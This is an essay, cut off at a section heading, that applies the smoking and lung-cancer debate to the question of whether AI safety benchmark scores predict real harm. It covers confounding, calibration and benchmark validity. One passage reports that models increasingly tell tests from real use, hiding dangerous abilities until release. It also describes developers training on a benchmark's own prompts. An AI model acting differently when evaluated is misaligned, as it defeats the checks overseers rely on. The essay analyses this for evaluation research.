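# Can observational causal criteria show that an AI risk metric predicts real harm?

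## Risk scores, incidents and causes

A company is choosing between two AI assistants to answer its customers. On a safety benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for marking the answers, assistant A refuses 95% of the harmful requests and assistant B refuses 80%. The company picks A because it expects A to hurt fewer people. The company may well be right, but the benchmark measures only refusals. The choice assumes that the assistant that refuses more harmful requests in the test will also cause less harm when real customers use it.

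People who act on a risk score assume that it predicts real harm. A risk score is any number or grade that expresses how safe or dangerous an AI system, or one of its outputs, is. Testing the assumption means comparing scores with harms that actually happened and, if the two are associated, asking why. Epidemiologists, who study patterns of illness and their causes, have long dealt with such questions because they often cannot experiment on the people they study. Their best-known example is the link between smoking and lung cancer.

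### Kinds of risk score

Many risk scores are benchmark results. HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, measures the share of requests that a system carries out. This is a misbehaviour rate, the share of a model's outputs that a grader (a person or another program) labels as undesired. A high HarmBench score indicates danger, whereas a high refusal rate in the buyer's comparison indicates safety. A misbehaviour rate of 5% does not mean that one conversation in twenty hurts somebody, because testers write their prompts to provoke bad answers, most customers ask for other things, and a bad answer usually does damage only when someone acts on it.

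Other scores grade the company. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that gives developers letter grades for their safety practices. Because one grade covers everything a company sells, a buyer who relies on it has to assume that a careful company makes safe products.

Some scores also rate single outputs. OpenAI's moderation tool gives a piece of text a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, such as violence or self-harm. A high score means the text probably belongs in that category. Software can use the score to block a message before anyone reads it.

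### Incidents and rates

An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, so harm that nobody records is not an incident. For example, a man who takes the wrong dose of a medicine on an assistant's advice, and recovers, may tell nobody. Minor harms, on the other hand, may be widely reported. A chatbot that insults a journalist may be the subject of a dozen articles. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but finds that systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are is still limited.

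Medicine has had the same problem. Between 1922 and 1947, annual deaths recorded as lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 to 9,287. Some writers attributed the rise to better diagnosis. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), the medical researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill accepted that better diagnosis had probably contributed but rejected it as the whole explanation, partly because recorded deaths had risen as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best diagnostic facilities. They had to decide how far they could trust the records before they could look for a cause.

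Even if every incident is recorded, comparing the risk of two assistants requires knowing how much each was used. Suppose assistant A has 30 incidents in 10 million conversations and assistant B has 20 in 2 million. A has more incidents, but its incident rate, the number of incidents divided by the amount of use, is 3 per million conversations, compared with 10 per million for B. Dividing A's rate by B's gives a rate ratio of 0.3. A rate ratio of 1 would mean the two rates were equal.

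CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, and found that the number of incidents had surged in recent years as AI came into wider use. That count would rise with use even if each conversation were as safe as before. CSET also concluded that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly correlated with a model's capability, and pointed to many harms that involved simple, single-purpose systems. Those cases show that a weak system can hurt people, but comparing its risk with a strong system's also requires knowing how much people used each.

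### Association and cause

Two things are associated when knowing one changes what you should expect of the other. If assistants with better scores have lower incident rates, score and incident rate are associated. This is useful for prediction, but it doesn't explain why they vary together. The British statistician Ronald Fisher liked his colleague Udny Yule's example that Britain had many divorces in years when it imported many apples. The correlation was large and statistically significant, but nobody concluded that importing apples caused divorces.

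*The Case Against the Cigarette*, an article from the time of the smoking dispute, gave a practical definition of a cause as a factor whose removal would make the disease less frequent. On that definition, a causal claim is about what would happen if somebody changed something. This is the sense that matters to anyone who wants to reduce harm, whether by taking cigarettes away or by altering an AI system.

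### The London patients

Doll and Hill, who both smoked, had no particular expectation about tobacco when they planned their investigation in 1947. Doll (2000) recalled in *Smoking and Lung Cancer* that he had suspected cars, either the exhaust or the tar on the new roads.

They ran a case-control study, a design that starts from people who already have the disease and looks back. Twenty London hospitals notified them of cancer patients. Interviewers asked these patients a set list of questions, and for each lung-cancer patient they also interviewed a cancer-free patient of the same sex and age group, normally in the same hospital. The main comparison covered 709 people with lung cancer and 709 controls. The researchers counted anyone who had ever smoked one cigarette a day for a year as a smoker.

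Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 (0.3%) were non-smokers, compared with 27 (4.2%) of the 649 male controls. Nearly all men of that generation smoked, so the amount they smoked is more informative. Among male smokers, 26.0% of those with lung cancer smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of those in the control group. Epidemiologists call the suspected cause, here smoking, the exposure. They call this pattern, in which more exposure goes with more of the outcome, a gradient.

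Doll listed chance, bias, confounding, and cause and effect as possible explanations for such a difference. Hill later developed this reasoning in a well-known 1965 lecture. Bias is an error in collecting the data that pushes the result one way. In this study it could have come from the interviewers, who nearly always knew which patients were thought to have lung cancer and might have pressed them harder about tobacco. The study happened to allow a check, because 209 patients whom the interviewers had believed to have lung cancer turned out to have something else. Biased interviewing would have made these patients look like heavy smokers, but their recorded smoking habits matched those of everyone else without the disease.

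A case-control study cannot give a death rate directly, because the investigators choose how many sick and healthy people to include. To work around this, Doll and Hill estimated how many Londoners smoked each amount, using assumptions they called speculative. They then estimated that people who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day had roughly 50 times the risk of non-smokers.

### The British doctors

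Senior clinicians advising the Ministry of Health were mostly unconvinced. Doll and Hill therefore began a cohort study, in which researchers record the exposure first and then wait to see who falls ill, so the diagnosis can't influence a patient's memory or an interviewer's suspicions. In 1951 they sent a short questionnaire about smoking to some 60,000 British doctors, and about 40,000 replied. Doctors were easy to trace because they had to keep their names on the medical register. Doll, Peto and colleagues (2004) add in *Mortality in relation to smoking* that doctors' causes of death were likely to be accurately certified.

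*Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Burney, 1959), a US Public Health Service statement, gives the results for the first four and a half years, when 84 of the male doctors aged 35 and over had died of lung cancer. *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) gives the results for fifty years, during which 1,052 of 34,439 men died of lung cancer. The table compares the two. All the death rates are adjusted for age, since older men die of lung cancer more often, and I divided each by the non-smokers' rate to get the rate ratio.

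| Smoking habit | Lung-cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year, first 4½ years | Rate ratio | Lung-cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year, 50 years | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 7 | 1 | 16.9 | 1 |
| Light smokers | 47 | 6.7 | 130.6 | 7.7 |
| Moderate smokers | 86 | 12.3 | 233.8 | 13.8 |
| Heavy smokers (about 25 or more a day) | 166 | 23.7 | 415.2 | 24.6 |

The death rates more than doubled over the longer period, while the ratios hardly changed. The fifty-year ratio for all current cigarette smokers is about 15. The 1950 study was right about the direction and the gradient, but its figure of 50 for heavy smokers was about twice the cohort's. Other researchers got a similar result in an American study of 187,783 men, which Burney also summarises. Those who had smoked only cigarettes died of lung cancer at ten times the rate of those who had never smoked.

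### Fisher's inherited trait

None of this satisfied Fisher, who had done much to develop the modern theory of experiments. Fisher (1957), in *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, argued that the data left two other explanations standing. Early, unnoticed disease might irritate the lungs and so lead people to smoke. Or some people might inherit a constitution that inclined them both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Epidemiologists draw such rival explanations as causal diagrams:

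- smoking → lung cancer
- smoking ← lung cancer
- smoking ← inherited trait → lung cancer

Each name stands for a variable, something that can differ from person to person. An arrow means that changing the variable at its tail would change the variable at its head. A missing arrow means there is no such direct effect. In the diagram with the trait, no arrow joins smoking to lung cancer, so persuading people to stop smoking would not prevent any cases of the disease. Both explanations can also be true, in which case the diagram has arrows from the trait to smoking and to cancer, and another from smoking to cancer.

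An invented example shows how the trait could produce an association by itself. Among 100,000 men who carry the trait, 80% smoke, and 100 per 100,000 die of lung cancer each year. Among another 100,000 who lack it, 20% smoke, and 10 per 100,000 die. In both groups, the death rate is the same for smokers and non-smokers. When the groups are combined, there are 82 deaths among the 100,000 smokers and 28 among the 100,000 non-smokers, a rate ratio of 2.9, although smoking caused none of the deaths. The difference disappears when smokers are compared with non-smokers separately among carriers and non-carriers. Even though the trait multiplies the death rate by ten, it produces a ratio of only 2.9, far below 15.

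For risk scores, a confounder is a factor that influences both the score and the recorded incidents, so that they move together even if neither explains the other. A careful developer might train its assistant to refuse harmful requests and also watch customers' accounts for abuse. Its assistant would then have a better score and fewer incidents even if the refusals prevented no incidents. Confounding also occurred in the doctors study, where smokers died more often of accidents, injury and poisoning. Doll and colleagues attributed most of that excess to heavier drinking and a taste for risk.

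Fisher had some evidence that his proposed trait influences smoking. *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (Fisher, 1958) compared the smoking habits of male twins in Germany and found distinct differences in 12 of 51 identical pairs and 16 of 31 non-identical pairs, which suggests that genes influence whether and what a man smokes. Fisher offered only an expectation that the same trait influences lung cancer. He also stressed that, in the 1950 data, a slightly smaller share of lung-cancer patients than of controls said they inhaled (61.6% against 67.2%). This was a fair objection to a simple theory of smoke damaging lungs, but the gap disappeared when Doll and Hill compared the lung-cancer patients with all their other patients and allowed for age and sex.

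According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, the inherited-trait explanation was rejected in the 1950s because lung cancer had multiplied within a few decades, and a population's genes do not change that fast. Fisher replied that he had never meant the trait to explain the rise, which might have some other cause. He added that women had taken up smoking in large numbers while lung cancer was growing faster in men. Doll and Hill had in effect answered this in 1950. Most women then old enough to get the disease had never smoked or had only recently started, and the cancer develops 20 to 50 years after smoking begins. Fisher's position was still logically possible, but it needed one cause for the rise and another for the difference between smokers and non-smokers, whereas smoking could explain both. A 1996 study of identical twin pairs in which only one twin smoked found more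 lung cancer in the smokers.

### Why nobody ran a trial

A randomized experiment would have settled the argument over smoking and cancer. If people are assigned to smoke at random, neither early cancer nor an inherited trait can explain why they smoke, so any sizeable difference in later disease must come from the smoking. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, Fisher (1958) described such an experiment, which would forbid a thousand teenagers ever to smoke and compel a thousand others, picked at random, to smoke at least thirty cigarettes a day. He called it "totally impossible" and did not blame Doll and Hill for not doing it.

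The same obstacle applies to AI. Fisher thought it fair to assign patients at random to an old or a new drug so long as no body of medical opinion could say with confidence which was better. By that standard, a developer may randomly assign users to one of two acceptable versions of an assistant, as developers already do. But it would be unethical to give randomly chosen people a system believed to be dangerous and count the injuries. A trial of users would also miss many of the victims. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudster's AI-written messages may never have used the system that wrote them.

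Laboratory tests before release avoid the ethical problem, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until after release. The remaining option is to observe systems once the public is using them, which is slow and open to the confounding that Fisher complained of. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Seven years passed between Doll and Hill's first paper on smoking and the British Medical Research Council's statement that the relationship was one of direct cause and effect, and few AI assistants stay on the market that long.

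## Three claims behind the word validated

Suppose a developer finds that, over two years of incident records, assistants with better scores on its safety benchmark had fewer incidents per conversation. It announces that it has validated the benchmark. A buyer concludes that the better-scoring assistant will hurt fewer customers. An engineer concludes that the benchmark measures something real about the system. A regulator concludes that making every company reach a refusal rate of 90% would prevent injuries. The comparison supports the buyer's conclusion as long as conditions stay the same, but the other two conclusions need more evidence.

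### What each claim says

The buyer relies on the predictive claim, which is that systems with different scores have different rates of later harm. These rates are written P(harm | score), the probability of harm given a system's score. You can estimate them without an experiment by recording systems' scores and then counting how often harm follows at each score.

The engineer makes the common-cause claim, that the score and the harm both arise from the same property of the system:

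- score ← property → harm

The property might be a readiness to go along with harmful requests, which can't be observed directly but produces bad answers both in the test and in real use. The property has to belong to the system itself. If incidents are rare because a careful company watches customers' accounts for abuse, the company's care is a confounder, and an engineer won't find the reason for the assistant's safety by looking inside it.

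The regulator has in mind the intervention claim, that changing a system so that its score improves will reduce harm. This claim concerns E[harm | do(change)], the average harm to expect if somebody made the change. The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that the change is made deliberately rather than merely observed. The claim has to specify the change, because a company can raise its refusal rate by training on a wide range of harmful requests or on the exact prompts in the test, and there is little reason to expect both methods to have the same effect on harm.

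| Claim | Evidence it needs | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Scores recorded before the harm, and later incident rates for the same systems | Choosing between systems |
| Common-cause | Signs that the score tracks the property, and that score and harm are no longer associated among systems alike in that property | Explaining a score and deciding what to investigate |
| Intervention | An experiment that makes the change, or observations good enough to rule out the other explanations | Training systems to improve the score, or regulating by it |

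*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) similarly distinguishes prediction from "counterfactual prediction", which means predicting what the world would be like if something in it had been different. More data of the same kind is not enough to get from the first to the second. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) summarises Pearl's work as showing that observations alone cannot in general answer questions about interventions.

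Suppose assistants with good scores have 3 incidents per million conversations and those with poor scores have 10. If refusals prevent the incidents, training the poor scorers to refuse will lower their rate to 3. If account monitoring alone prevents them, the same training will leave the rate at 10. Scores and incident counts from before the training would be the same in both cases.

Medical researchers often confuse prediction with causation. Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction or causality?*, examined 180 observational studies from leading journals and judged that 46 did so. Of the 47 studies that set out to predict, 14 interpreted their predictors as causes, often by suggesting that patients change them. One presented a risk score for dementia and described a high body-mass index as protective. Ramspek and colleagues point out that taking medication may predict death,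 but patients should not stop taking it in the hope of living longer.

### Yellow fingers

Smoking stains the fingers and causes lung cancer. Schooling and Jones (2018) use this example of a misleading association in *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"*. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer, so an insurer that knew nothing else about its customers could sensibly charge people with stained fingers more. The common-cause claim is also true, because smoking causes both. But scrubbing off the stains doesn't prevent cancer, whereas giving up smoking does and also lets the stains fade. Two changes can therefore improve the "score" equally even though only one of them reduces the harm.

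John, Louis and colleagues (2015), in *Tobacco Stained Fingers and Its Association with Death and Hospital Admission*, studied real stains, although they compared smokers with other smokers and counted deaths from any cause. They followed 73 patients of a Swiss hospital who had tobacco stains on their fingers and 70 smokers who had none, for a median of five and a half years. In the stained group 43 died, compared with 26 in the other group, and the death rate was 1.6 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 2.7). The stained patients had also smoked more, and more of them drank heavily or had cancer. After the researchers adjusted for these differences and for age, sex and diabetes, the ratio was 0.8 (0.4 to 1.4). The study is too small to show that no association remained, but the result fits the common-cause diagram, in which a marker stops predicting the outcome when the people compared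 are alike in the underlying property.

By contrast, patients with stains were readmitted to hospital sooner, at 2.1 times the rate of other patients, and the ratio was still 1.6 after adjustment. The stains are not a plausible cause, and John and colleagues suggest that the explanation is frailty, which they had not measured. An association can therefore remain after adjustment for every variable the researchers recorded and still not be causal.

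The mistake is obvious with fingers, but it was much harder to see with high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol, the "good" cholesterol. People with more HDL have less heart disease, and researchers long assumed that raising it would help. According to Schooling and Jones, it took more than 35 years of expensive research, including the failure of a new class of drugs, to identify HDL as a predictor but not a cause.

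Like the stain, a risk score usually causes no harm itself. The exception is when people or software react to it, for instance by checking an assistant less because it has a good grade. Hill's viewpoints, or any other test of causation, should therefore be applied to the property behind a benchmark result rather than to the result itself, and researchers have to say what that property is before they can test whether it causes harm.

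Broadbent and Grote (2022), in *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?*, challenge the idea that interventions always need causal knowledge first. They accept that a barometer can predict the weather even though moving its needle won't change it. But they discuss a DeepMind model that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients and would have flagged 2.7% of cases for a closer look. Its developers wanted accurate predictions and did not try to find causes. Broadbent and Grote recommend caution rather than the ban others would impose, arguing that the lack of a causal account is a poor reason to forbid the model if doctors who follow its alerts save more patients.

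This seems right but incomplete. Vindicating the model would require comparing patients treated with and without its alerts, which would provide evidence about an intervention. A record of correct predictions from before anyone acted on them would not be enough. The doctors would also be changing the patient's fluids and medicines, not the model's score.

### When conditions change

If better scores have gone with fewer incidents, the score will keep predicting incidents as long as the same kinds of systems serve the same kinds of customers. Under those conditions, a buyer who only wants to choose between two assistants doesn't need to know why the score works. If the systems or customers change, it may stop predicting incidents.

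Suppose some assistants have a flaw that makes them easy to talk into harmful answers. Flawed assistants have 10 incidents per million conversations and sound ones have 2. If score and harm are linked only through the flaw, then

P(harm | score) = P(harm | flaw) × P(flaw | score) + P(harm | no flaw) × P(no flaw | score).

At first, 10% of the assistants with a good score have the flaw, so good scorers average 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 incidents per million conversations. Among those with a poor score, 90% have the flaw, and the average is 9.2. Then developers start training on the test's own prompts, and many flawed assistants pass. Half of the good scorers now have the flaw, so their average rises to 6. The flaw is no more dangerous than before, but a buyer who still expects 2.8 will see more than twice as many incidents.

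Other changes affect the harm side of the formula. If companies let their assistants move customers' money, a flaw that used to produce a rude or foolish answer may empty an account. The old association doesn't show how far either change will shift the forecast. Estimating that requires knowing what produces the score and how the flaw leads to harm, so even someone who only wants to predict has to answer the causal questions.

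The stains have the same weakness. In the Swiss study, 47% of the patients with stained fingers smoked unfiltered cigarettes, compared with 17% of the others. If every smoker switched to filters, clean fingers would probably become a less reliable sign of light smoking. Schooling and Jones give the example of Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from internet searches for symptoms. It became inaccurate, possibly because the relation between searches and flu changed and the model wasn't updated. Image-recognition programs fail in a similar way. Broadbent and Grote describe one that told dogs from wolves very well, but it had been using the background and failed when given pictures of dogs in snow.

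### Discrimination and calibration

A score can predict well in one respect and badly in another. Discrimination is how well it ranks cases that end in harm above those that do not. Calibration is how closely its predicted probabilities match how often harm occurs. In an example from *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, if a well-calibrated model predicts a 30% chance of some event for every patient in a group, 30% of them have it.

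Imagine six assistants, each with a score that states its chance of a serious incident in the coming year, so that high means dangerous.

| Assistant | Score | Serious incident within the year |
|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | Yes |
| Q | 60% | No |
| R | 40% | Yes |
| S | 30% | No |
| T | 20% | No |
| U | 10% | No |

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Pairing each assistant that had an incident with each one that did not gives eight pairs. P scores higher than all four incident-free assistants, and R scores higher than three of them but lower than Q. The AUC is therefore 7/8, or 0.875. A perfect AUC is 1, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

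Adding up the scores gives a first check on calibration. They predict 2.4 incidents and there were 2, which is close, although six assistants are far too few to establish much. Halving every score would leave the order and the AUC unchanged, but the scores would then predict only 1.2 incidents. That wouldn't affect a choice between P and U, but it could badly mislead someone deciding whether P is safe enough to release or what to charge for insuring it.

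The Framingham score, a medical risk score, estimates a healthy person's ten-year risk of heart disease from facts such as age, smoking and blood pressure. Schooling and Jones note that researchers often have to recalibrate it before it gives the correct absolute risk in a new population. Nobody can yet check the calibration of most AI benchmarks, because somebody would first have to work out how many incidents correspond to, say, a refusal rate of 95%.

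An AUC also depends on the cases used to calculate it. *Model-Based ROC Curve* warns that differences in the mix of patients can change a model's measured discrimination. Likewise, a benchmark may have an excellent AUC across a collection that runs from reckless hobby projects to cautious commercial products, yet be almost no help to a buyer comparing two similar products from careful companies.

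AUC doesn't show whether a score measures a cause. Davey Smith (2011) describes a woman who had smoked for 93 years when she turned 100. People like her help to explain why many epidemiological models have low AUCs. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer, but even among the heavy smokers in the British doctors study, only about 4 in 1,000 died of it each year. A cause that everyone shares can't predict differences between them, so if every assistant had the same dangerous flaw, comparing assistants wouldn't reveal it.

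### The "AI epidemiology" proposal

Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes to find risky AI outputs by their statistical patterns, without looking inside the models. The proposal covers advice that AI systems give to professionals such as doctors, lenders and lawyers. A second language model, called the judge, grades each piece of advice as high, medium or low on two scales. Policy alignment is how well the advice follows the rules that apply, and evidential alignment is how well the available evidence supports the reasons given. On both scales, high means safe. For example, an AI system might recommend rejecting a mortgage application because the applicant has not been in their job for long. This advice may follow the lender's policy and still get a low evidential grade, since a short employment history only weakly predicts default once income stability is taken into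 account.

The proposal has two versions. The December 2025 version treats alignment and accuracy scores as exposures, like cholesterol in heart research, and calls a strong correlation sufficient for judgment. It is based on three ophthalmology cases and one expert.

Cholesterol is an awkward model for this premise, because HDL cholesterol turned out to predict heart disease without causing it. An alignment score is also further removed from the harm than any kind of cholesterol, since cholesterol is in the patient's blood and the score is a judge's opinion of a text. The exposure, if there is one, is the advice that the doctor follows. In the proposal's favour, the judge grades the actual advice, so its score is closer to real harm than a benchmark result can be. Advice that contradicts sound medical guidelines could well injure someone, so the common-cause claim is plausible.

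Whether a strong correlation is enough depends on what it is used to decide. It could be enough for deciding which pieces of advice a human should check first, as long as the checking does some good. It would not show that training a system to get higher alignment scores makes patients safer. Three cases are also too few to establish a strong correlation, because three scores and three outcomes will fall in the same order by chance one time in six.

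The version that the journal *AI & Society* accepted in July 2026 is much more careful. It separates three claims of its own: that a judge can grade advice reliably, that the grades are useful warnings for experts and institutions, and that the grades are associated with later outcomes. Tempest-Walters leaves the last claim to a future third stage, which would link the grades to records that institutions already keep. By then the experts will have seen the grades and may have overruled the low-scoring advice, which will complicate the comparison between grades and outcomes. Even a clear association would support the predictive claim without settling the intervention claim.

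The accepted version includes a small test of the judge. It uses 19 fictional rheumatology cases, each with three treatment plans, one from GPT-3.5, one from GPT-4 and one from a board of specialists. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all 57 plans twice under identical settings. Tempest-Walters reports the agreement between the two rounds as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between the plans rather than inconsistency in the judge. An ICC of 1 means perfect repeatability. Policy alignment reached 0.83 and evidential alignment 0.77, both above the paper's 0.75 threshold for good agreement.

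The judge also graded how serious the harm could be if each plan were wrong. Those grades matched 88% of the time, but their ICC was only 0.16 because 52 of the 57 plans were in the most serious category, which left hardly any variation for the judge to reproduce.

Repeatability is necessary, because a score that changes at random from one day to the next cannot predict much. But a repeatable score is not necessarily valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. A program that graded each plan by counting its commas would have an ICC of 1. In the test, GPT-4 averaged 2.11 out of 3 on evidential alignment and the specialists averaged 1.95, although the study that supplied the cases had found the specialists' plans preferable. Tempest-Walters explains that the specialists gave terse reasons and used evidence from outside the guideline document, while the judge had only that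 document to check against. The judge could therefore mark a true statement as unsupported, and do so again on the second round. The paper states that reliability is not validity. Since the patients were fictional, the test could not have shown whether low-scoring plans hurt people.

### Acting before the mechanism was known

Tempest-Walters's best argument is historical. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, and governments began to act, decades before anyone understood how tobacco smoke damages cells. John Snow traced cholera to contaminated water without knowing about the bacterium. Tempest-Walters argues that, likewise, nobody should have to understand the inside of a neural network before acting on evidence that its outputs do harm.

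The history of smoking research is a good answer to people who would put off action until researchers can explain the models, but not knowing how a cause works is different from not knowing whether it is a cause. The 1964 Surgeon General's committee argued about the word "cause", could neither define it precisely nor find a replacement, and deliberately used it anyway.

Lipton and Ødegaard (2005), in *Causal thinking and causal language in epidemiology*, think the committee didn't need the word. They argue that if a finding lets people predict and intervene, calling the relationship causal adds nothing. This is probably the most helpful position for Tempest-Walters, but it keeps more of the causal claim than it seems to. Lipton and Ødegaard regard the statement that smoking two packs a day increases the risk of lung cancer tenfold as already a kind of causal argument, and nobody would say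 in the same sense that yellow fingers increase the risk.

The evidence on smoking also went well beyond a correlation. Stained fingers correlate with lung cancer too, but washing them would not prevent it. One argument, which *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer* quotes, uses the size of the effect. In the invented example, Fisher's inherited trait was four times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If smoking itself is harmless, such a trait cannot produce a rate ratio above 4, however deadly it is. To explain the ratio of about 15 in the doctors study, a trait would have to be at least fifteen times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found one. Nobody can apply this reasoning to alignment scores yet, because there is no rate ratio for them.

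The smoking research counts against one of the proposal's own premises, that measurement must be standardized before anyone studies outcomes. Tempest-Walters takes this premise from cholesterol research, where laboratories had to agree on their methods before their results could be compared. Doll and Hill asked people how much they smoked, and the effect was large enough to show despite the crude measurements. A developer with scores and incident records could look for a large effect now, without waiting for a perfect judge. If it found nothing, it would not know whether the score was unrelated to harm or too noisy to show the relation.

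## Whether safety scores measure one stable thing

Poor measurement can hide a real effect. Suppose a study includes equal numbers of smokers and non-smokers, and lung cancer kills 150 per 100,000 smokers a year and 10 per 100,000 non-smokers, a rate ratio of 15. If a random 20% of each group is recorded as belonging to the other, the recorded smokers have a death rate of 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 10 = 122 per 100,000, and the recorded non-smokers have a rate of 0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 10 = 38. The rate ratio falls to 3.2. That is still a large effect, but a true ratio of 1.5 would shrink to about 1.3, which a small study could easily miss.

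A benchmark is meant to measure some property of an AI system, but it may measure that property noisily or measure something else.

### Reliability and validity

The ICC that Tempest-Walters reported for the AI judge is a measure of reliability. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, treats a measured score as the sum of a true score and an error, which gives a general formula:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors).

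Reliability therefore depends on which assistants are tested. Suppose assistants' true refusal rates, where a higher rate means a safer assistant, have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the test's measurement error has a standard deviation of 5. The reliability is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8. If developers improve their assistants until the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the error stays the same, the reliability falls to 9/(9 + 25), or about 0.26.

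Researchers often check construct validity, which is whether a score measures the concept (or construct) it is meant to measure, by comparing scores with one another. Convergent validity means that different measurements of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity means that measurements of different constructs agree less. For example, two bathroom scales should rank a group of people in nearly the same order, and that order should differ from their ranking by height. If a new scale's ranking is closer to the height ranking than to the rankings from other scales, it is probably measuring height.

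### Benchmarks with the same label

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They gave a shared label, such as "refusal" or "bias", to benchmarks whose creators described similar aims. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both rank the models in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one ranking reverses the other. They left out eight benchmarks that could not rank the models reliably.

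Capability benchmarks with the same label consistently agreed with each other. Correlations between benchmarks sharing the label refusal, bias or safety detection (recognising unsafe text) varied widely and were often near or below zero. An assistant that ranks well on one bias benchmark may therefore rank poorly on another.

Noise alone could weaken these correlations. Psychologists have the same difficulty with tests of self-control, and *The reliability paradox* compares correlations between four such tests before and after correcting for unreliability. But Desai and colleagues used up to 1,000 prompts per benchmark, and with 1,000 prompts the standard error of a pass rate is at most 1.6 percentage points. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation unless the models' pass rates were very close.

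In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format (multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, or free answers graded by a language model) predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a label. Changing the format also changes the scores. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put otherwise identical questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points.

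Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.15 higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). High accuracy is supposed to mean that a model is unbiased, and it is often the only bias result that companies report with a new model. One BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. If companies with better BBQ scores had fewer discrimination complaints, the reason might therefore be that their models reason better. The same problem affects other safety scores that track capability.

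### Swapping the prompts and the scorer

A benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, which is the program and rules used to mark the answers. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) separated the two in five benchmarks of harmful requests, all based on AI companies' usage policies. Thirteen open models answered each prompt once, and all five scorers marked the same answers.

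The scorers disagreed widely. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the benchmark's own scorer labelled 97% of the answers unsafe, while StrongREJECT's scorer labelled about 45% of the same answers unsafe and JailbreakBench's about 12%. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost anything that looks like an answer, whereas JailbreakBench's requires specific harmful details. Across the study, changing the scorer moved a model's misbehaviour rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099). This held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive.

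Changing the scorer changed the order of the models as well as their scores, mainly in the middle of the ranking. A scorer that is equally strict with every model would have little effect on a validation study, because it would keep the models in the same order. Even without the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which could hardly tell the models apart, one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions, while Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest. Buyers need a benchmark mainly for the hard choices between models in the middle, because they rarely need help telling the best model from one whose refusals somebody has deliberately removed.

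Agreement also depended on the kind of harm. For each harm, the table gives the average correlation between different benchmarks' rankings for that harm, and the average correlation between those rankings and the rankings for other harms within the same benchmark. If the first number is higher, that is some evidence that the category is distinct and measurable.

| Kind of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
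|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Four of the ten categories passed, all by small margins. Privacy failed because scorers apply different standards. For example, when a prompt asks how surveillance cameras can be used to obtain private information, some scorers penalise any real explanation, while others penalise only usable instructions. Fraud did better, but a model's ranking on fraud is close to its ranking on other harms, so a fraud score may largely reflect a general tendency to comply.

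Most safety benchmarks don't measure how bad each answer is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. An assistant that writes insults in 5% of its answers can therefore have the same misbehaviour rate as one that gives working recipes for poison in 5%, even though the resulting incidents would be very different.

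### Is there one trait of refusing harmful requests?

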